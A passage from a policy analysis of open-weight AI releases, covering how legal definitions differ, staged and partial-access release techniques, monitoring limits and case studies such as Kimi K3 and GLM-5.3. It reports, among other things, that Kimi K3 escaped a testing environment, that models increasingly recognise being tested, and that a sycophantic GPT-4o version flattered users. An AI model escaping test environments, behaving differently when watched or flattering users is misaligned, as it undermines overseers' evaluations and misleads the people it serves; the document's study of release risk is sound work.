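| H.R. 10152 | Government support for American models | No support |
| H.R. 8283 and the Senate bill | No protection | Protection against foreign extraction |

Companies may not know whether an open-weight or closed label is better for them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that leaving open-weight models out of the White House framework could help their developers by sparing them regulatory obstacles. It could also hurt them if customers prefer closed models that look government-approved. Some companies that work with open weights are unsure whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to.

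Future rules could give companies a reason to claim the open-weight label or to avoid it. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes protecting AI companies from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. That protection could give a large company a strong reason to offer a split or locked model and call it open-weight. But some officials have considered restricting open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Restrictions would give a company with a split model a reason to argue that the model isn't open-weight, because some layers are withheld.

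The label can also mislead customers about how exposed they are to government orders. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two new closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Access to Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. A developer could comply with a similar order for a split or attested model. A foreign hospital with the model on its own disks might have chosen it to avoid this risk, especially if the developer had advertised it as open-weight.

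For now, developers gain little legal benefit from applying the open-weight label too broadly. The EU exemption removes three duties to provide information or appoint a representative, and it doesn't cover the most powerful models. The White House review is voluntary, and the bills are not law. Developers have more to gain from using the label in marketing, but their legal incentive to misuse it will grow if Congress attaches funding or legal protection to it.

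### One definition or several

A single definition across all these laws would stop a developer from telling one agency that a release is open and another that it is closed. Customers would know what they were getting, and a small company would have to check its model only once. When the Commission defined general-purpose models, it similarly said that the conditions should be simple to check because so many organisations have to apply them.

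However, a definition that works for one law can produce odd results in another. Suppose the White House adopted the EU's definition. An American company could publish all the weights of a powerful model under a licence like K3's, with a clause requiring a separate agreement for large cloud companies. The model would not be open source, so the government would ask to review it. If the company deleted the clause, the model would fall outside the review, even though the clause had nothing to do with the model's capabilities or how easily people could misuse it.

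The laws differ because they address different problems. The EU exemption is about information, so it makes sense to ask whether people can read the weights and learn how the model works. A review before release is about danger, so the useful question is whether the developer could still withdraw the model if something went wrong. If not, that is a reason for more testing. California's law covers harm from any kind of access, which justifies its broad definition of "deploy".

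A more sceptical view is that lawmakers should rely less on the open/closed distinction. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* argues that federal law should treat technologies even-handedly and regulate conduct instead of code. It raises the question of how a ban on Chinese open models would apply to one that an American startup had improved, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. A split model presents similar difficulties, since a rule about "open models" might cover the published layers, the server, both or neither.

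The case for separate definitions is stronger, provided that lawmakers say what they mean by "open". The EU comes closest to doing this, because the Commission explains what people must be able to do with the weights. If each law defined the term, a model could be open under one law and closed under another without contradiction, because the laws would apply different tests. The current confusion in the United States comes largely from using "open" and "closed-source" without saying what users must be able to do.

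Some duties don't depend on whether a model counts as open-weight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026. A company can meet these commitments whether it publishes all of a model's weights, 95% of them or none.

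## Partial access as a stage before full release

A developer may want to use a split or locked model as a step towards publishing all the weights, however the law classifies it. Casper and colleagues assume that all three techniques would let the developer monitor use and assess risk during this step. For this to work, the developer has to observe something useful and be able to change its plans in response.

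### Who gets access, and what would stop the next step

In a staged deployment, the developer decides at each step who gets access next, what to watch for, and which findings would halt the release. The table shows how a cautious developer might release the hypothetical 80-layer model.

| Stage | Who gets access | What the developer observes | What would stop the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Two outside teams, with all the weights | What the model can do after hostile fine-tuning | The altered model gives dangerous help that people cannot get elsewhere |
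| API | Anyone with an account | Requests and answers | Serious misuse or harm to ordinary users that further training does not prevent |
| Split release | Anyone who can run 76 layers | How people use the model on their own machines | Users remove safeguards cheaply and do dangerous things with the result |
| Full release | Everyone | Public copies and news reports | Nothing, because the developer cannot recall the weights |

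*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes AI companies' safety policies as if-then commitments. If a model's measured abilities cross a threshold, the company takes steps it chose beforehand, such as restricting access to verified users. Nobody yet knows whether companies would keep these commitments under pressure.

A stage can prevent a bad release only if the developer both notices the problem and acts on it. For a model that is too dangerous to publish,

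chance of preventing release = chance of finding the danger × chance of acting on it.

If a partial-access stage has a 60% chance of revealing that a model is dangerous, and the developer then has a 50% chance of withholding the weights, the stage would prevent 30% of dangerous releases. It would prevent none if the developer will publish on a fixed date regardless, although other people may use the time to prepare.

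In November 2026, the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai proposed rules for deciding when to publish a model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green-zone model straight away, because the risk is acceptable even if people remove its safeguards. A yellow-zone model should get a staged or restricted release, for example through an API while the developer evaluates whether to publish the weights. The developer should suspend the release of a red-zone model.

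Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever the form of release changes. Moving the 80-layer model from an API to a split release would therefore require new tests, even if the weights stayed the same. They would set lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones, since a developer cannot control who uses published weights or how people modify them.

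### What the developer can see under each technique

In split inference, the developer's server helps produce every token, so the developer can always see how much each account uses the model. How much of the text the developer can read depends on which layers it kept. If it kept the first layers, the user's device sends it every token of the prompt and the answer, so it can read almost everything, as it could with an API.

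If the developer has the last layers instead, it calculates the scores for each next token, so it can follow the answer closely. The prompt reaches it only as activations. These would offer little protection, because the developer knows the weights of the layers that produced them. In most language models, the activation for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The developer could in principle recover a prompt one token at a time, by running every possible token through its own copy of the 76 layers and looking for a match. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would take at most

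1,000 × 128,256 ≈ 128 million trials.

The search is too much work to run for every user, but it is feasible for a few suspicious accounts. It would become unreliable if a user had fine-tuned the 76 layers, because the developer's copy would no longer match theirs.

The developer could check for tampering by requiring users to send their text along with the activations. It could then run the text through the original layers and compare the results with the activations it received. A large difference would suggest that the user had changed the layers or sent false text. The developer would still not know what data the user had used to change them, or why.

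Hardware locks vary much more in what the developer can see. If the weights resist compression or unlock with a chip's fingerprint, the developer sees nothing after the download. With an attested key, it sees when each machine requests to start the model. The approved program could also report more. For example, it could check requests inside the enclave for signs of misuse and send the developer only weekly totals. A hospital could audit the source code to confirm that no patient data left the building. But the developer could not read the flagged requests to check whether they were actually misuse.

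With homomorphic encryption, what the developer can see depends on who holds the keys. A developer that encrypts every input and decrypts every result can normally read both. If anyone can encrypt inputs with a public key, the developer sees only the results, though it can often infer the inputs from them. If the user holds the only key, the developer can do little more than count requests.

| Kind of release | What the developer can see | Cost to users' privacy |
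|---|---|---|
| Split model, developer has the first layers | Prompts and nearly all of each answer | High |
| Split model, developer has the last layers | Answers, and prompts with some effort | High |
| Weights that resist compression or need a chip's fingerprint | Nothing after the download | None |
| Key released after attestation | Each start, plus whatever the approved program reports | Low to high, depending on the program |
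| Encrypted weights, developer encrypts inputs | Inputs and answers | High |
| Encrypted weights, anyone can encrypt inputs | Answers | Fairly high |

Casper and colleagues' premise therefore holds for split models and encrypted weights but fails for two of the three hardware locks. Where it holds, the developer gains visibility mostly by removing the privacy that makes people want to run a model locally. An enclave that reports totals is the best compromise, but it provides the least evidence.

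### Simpler stages

A developer that wants to observe how people use a model can offer an API, which lets the developer see complete prompts and answers without releasing any of the weights. A split release has no clear advantage over an API for observing ordinary use, and it is slower.

Gated downloads let approved users do everything they could do after a public release, but the developer learns what they did only if they report it.

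A fine-tuning API shows the developer how people want to change the model. Companies normally try to block harmful training data, which gives malicious users a reason to disguise it. Casper and colleagues suggest usually leaving the data unrestricted when the API is a stage before an open release, so that the developer can observe realistic misuse. Malicious users would then have "little to no incentive" to hide what they were doing.

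This is too optimistic. Even if nothing blocks their data, people may still have reasons to hide, because they may fear losing their accounts or attracting police attention. The developer would also be training harmful models on its own servers and would have to decide when to intervene, and its lawyers might well object.

An auditor with full access to the weights can fine-tune the model for harmful purposes and measure how capable it becomes before a criminal tries to do the same. In August 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute compared the available methods for managing the risks of open-weight models. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* identifies full-access audits and the filtering of training data as two of the most important. It also lists staged deployment, checking customers' identities and not publishing high-risk models at all. The ratings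 were the researchers' best guesses, and they expected that further research might change them.

The institute's reasoning is persuasive because tests that only send prompts and read answers cannot assess what happens after someone modifies the model. Auditors can modify and test the model without a public release, and they see much more of it than any user of a split or locked model does.

### What partial access could reveal that other stages do not

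A developer could use a split release to learn how people modify a model with their own tools, and how popular each method is, while still being able to switch off its server. A fine-tuning API offers a fixed set of options, whereas people with 76 layers on disk can also delete weights, merge the model with another one or adjust its activations while it runs. Casper and colleagues point out that tamper-resistance research has concentrated on fine-tuning and has not properly tested defences against these other methods.

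An attested release could reach organisations that refuse to send data to an API. For example, a developer might discover that hospitals use the model for medication decisions, and test it more thoroughly for that purpose before publishing the weights.

A split release also tests whether outsiders can rebuild the missing layers. If somebody does so within a month, the developer learns that its protection was weak, but by then it has lost control of the model. An audit is therefore a better way to test the protection.

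The users of a large split model would not be typical, though. They need enough hardware to run nearly all of it, while many people would use the finished release through a cloud company. The delay also discourages long tasks. In one government test of hacking ability, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. If a split model wrote only a tenth of those itself, at the limit of 20 tokens per second from the earlier example, it would need

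10,000,000 ÷ 20 = 500,000 seconds,

or almost six days. People with such plans would probably use another model, and the developer would not see the kind of misuse it most needed to know about.

### GPT-2 and gpt-oss

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known staged release of a language model. The company published versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Before the last release, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

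Each of those stages was a complete open-weight release of a smaller model. OpenAI could decline to publish the next size but could not withdraw the models it had already published. Its evidence also came from weaker models than the one it was considering publishing. Split inference would let a developer withdraw access and observe the same model it planned to release.

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI relied on tampering tests, in which its researchers trained the model for harmful uses and compared the results with those of other open and closed models. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, whose weights were already public, did about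 as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities to those people already had, and it published the model. The decision is debatable, but OpenAI had evidence from tests of altered versions of the model itself, which it could not have obtained by monitoring ordinary users. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

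### The eleven days before Kimi K3's weights

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its apps and API on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. In its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, it explained that it was working with hosting companies and open-source programmers to settle technical details and make the launch reliable. Moonshot met the deadline, according to *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026).

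Government testers used the interval. On 23 July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability. CAISI (2026) reports these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Takes full control of a target program, in 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
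| Completes that attack, in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

K3 was clearly behind the leading closed models but ahead of GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result probably overstates what K3 could do against a well-run company.

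The assessment was useful, but API access limited it. Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, the testers ran only some of their tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark. UK AISI had planned to test K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models once the weights were public, so a fuller test would come too late to affect the release. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the technical report came out with the weights, so outside experts could not study it beforehand either.

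In August, the security company Frontier Security said K3 had escaped from one of UK AISI's testing environments, according to The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. The model did not try to break into other companies' websites. Moonshot could have delayed releasing the weights if it had learned of the escape while K3 was available only through its API, but by August it could no longer withdraw them.

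K3 was therefore released in stages, first through an API and then as open weights. But Moonshot gave a technical reason for the 11-day interval and had set a deadline for releasing the weights in advance. The public learned something about the risks during the interval, though there is no sign that any finding would have stopped the release.

### Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3

A few weeks later, on 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would delay the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that this ability had developed faster than it expected. Selected security companies and researchers got access first. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to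 KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

In eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI says that, to his knowledge, Z.ai is the first Chinese lab to publicly give safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of staged access and say Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.ai co-wrote that account, so it is less independent than the government tests of K3.

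The restrictions on GLM-5.3 were temporary. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts them with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

Neither Moonshot nor Z.ai withheld layers, locked the model to particular hardware or encrypted the weights for users. No developer appears to have used any of these three techniques as a stage before full release, so using them this way remains a proposal. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated encrypted parameters or hardware-held keys as safeguards for the open weights of a frontier model.

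### What 10,000 monitored users can show

Suppose a developer gives 10,000 people access to the 80-layer model, monitors them for a month and finds no serious misuse. Let p be the share of users who would misuse the model in that time. If users act independently, the chance of finding no misuse among n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

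(1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

If the model then gains 3 million users, a rate of 0.03% would mean

0.0003 × 3,000,000 = 900 cases of misuse.

The true number could be zero, but we cannot rule out 900 from one month with no observed incidents. A larger trial would lower that figure only in proportion to its size.

| Monitored users, with no misuse found | Upper bound on the rate | Possible cases among 3 million users |
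|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 9,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 900 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 90 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 9 |

To bring the last column below one case, the developer would have to monitor about 9 million people, three times as many as would eventually use the model.

These figures assume that monitoring catches every case and that the 10,000 people resemble later users. If monitoring catches only half the cases, the bound doubles to 1,800. If people who intend harm are also only a tenth as likely as others to join a monitored trial, the bound rises to 18,000.

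The number of cases also doesn't measure how severe they are. A developer might accept 900 people writing spam but not one person making a biological weapon. A trial of this size is almost useless for judging the risk of rare and catastrophic misuse, so the developer has to consider what the model would enable a capable attacker to do.

Finding misuse is much more informative than finding none. Five cases among 10,000 users would suggest about 1,500 among 3 million, which might be enough to stop a release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger making the same point about safety tests in general, that they can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

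### Whether monitored users behave normally

People who plan to do something illegal have good reason to avoid a model whose developer can read their requests, especially if the developer has announced when it will release the weights. Anyone who wanted to use Kimi K3 without Moonshot seeing their requests had to wait only 11 days. Models may also behave differently. Tse and colleagues warn that advanced models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

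Not all harm is deliberate, however. People who used the overly flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, were not trying to hide anything. A monitored stage is a reasonable way to find such problems, along with common errors and unexpected but innocent uses, but it is poorly suited to estimating how many criminals will want the model later.

### Tampering that nobody has tried yet

Monitoring a model during partial access can also fail to show what it could do after further training. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and according to its model card, every improvement came from post-training. KIberblick reports that on ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, Z.ai measured 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and 54.4 for GLM-5.3. CAISI also measured about 24% for GLM-5.2, so at least that score looks reliable.

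GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another team with enough money and skill might have trained it to do much the same. Nobody could have predicted that from ordinary use of GLM-5.2. A preliminary stage that offered access through an attested enclave or an ordinary API wouldn't show what further training could do either, because users couldn't train the model. Split inference allows some training, but the best-equipped attackers may prefer to wait for the complete weights.

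The average user's skill matters less than one might expect because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A developer should therefore base its decision on what the most capable likely attacker could achieve. Tampering tests measure this more directly than partial access does.

### Pressure from rivals

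While a developer spends six months on a staged release, a competitor may publish a similar model. In August 2019, two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, three months before OpenAI released the original. Companies also have different standards, and *Beyond the Binary* notes that one can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

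Politics can add to the pressure. According to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026), the US government accused Moonshot of copying abilities from American models while the company was preparing K3's weights, and officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot denied the accusation and kept to its schedule. Another developer might have published early, before any restrictions took effect.

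Competition also reduces the benefit of waiting. If people can already download an equally capable model, holding back another one prevents little harm. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning for a single release but warn that small increases in risk add up. If each of five successive releases raised the risk by 10% over the one before, the total increase would be

1.1⁵ − 1 ≈ 61%.

Each developer could truthfully say that its own model had made little difference.

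Even a short delay can help defenders. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes UK AISI's warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's best hacking abilities become available without safeguards. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it also launched a public record of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. The two-week delay gave maintainers some time to fix these vulnerabilities, though probably not enough to fix them all.

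### The step that cannot be undone

A developer that releases a model in stages still loses control of it when it releases the weights. UK AISI suggests that the developer could at least release a safer model to make a harmful one obsolete sooner, but people could keep using the copies they have.

The best argument for releasing a model in stages is that a developer can end a delay at any time but cannot recall published weights. During the delay, researchers cannot study the weights and hospitals cannot run the model independently. Partial access could provide some of the benefits of full release in the meantime. An attested release would let a hospital keep its data on site, and a split release would let researchers study 95% of a model. These benefits may be a better reason to use the techniques than the monitoring they allow, provided that users understand the developer might never release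 the full weights.
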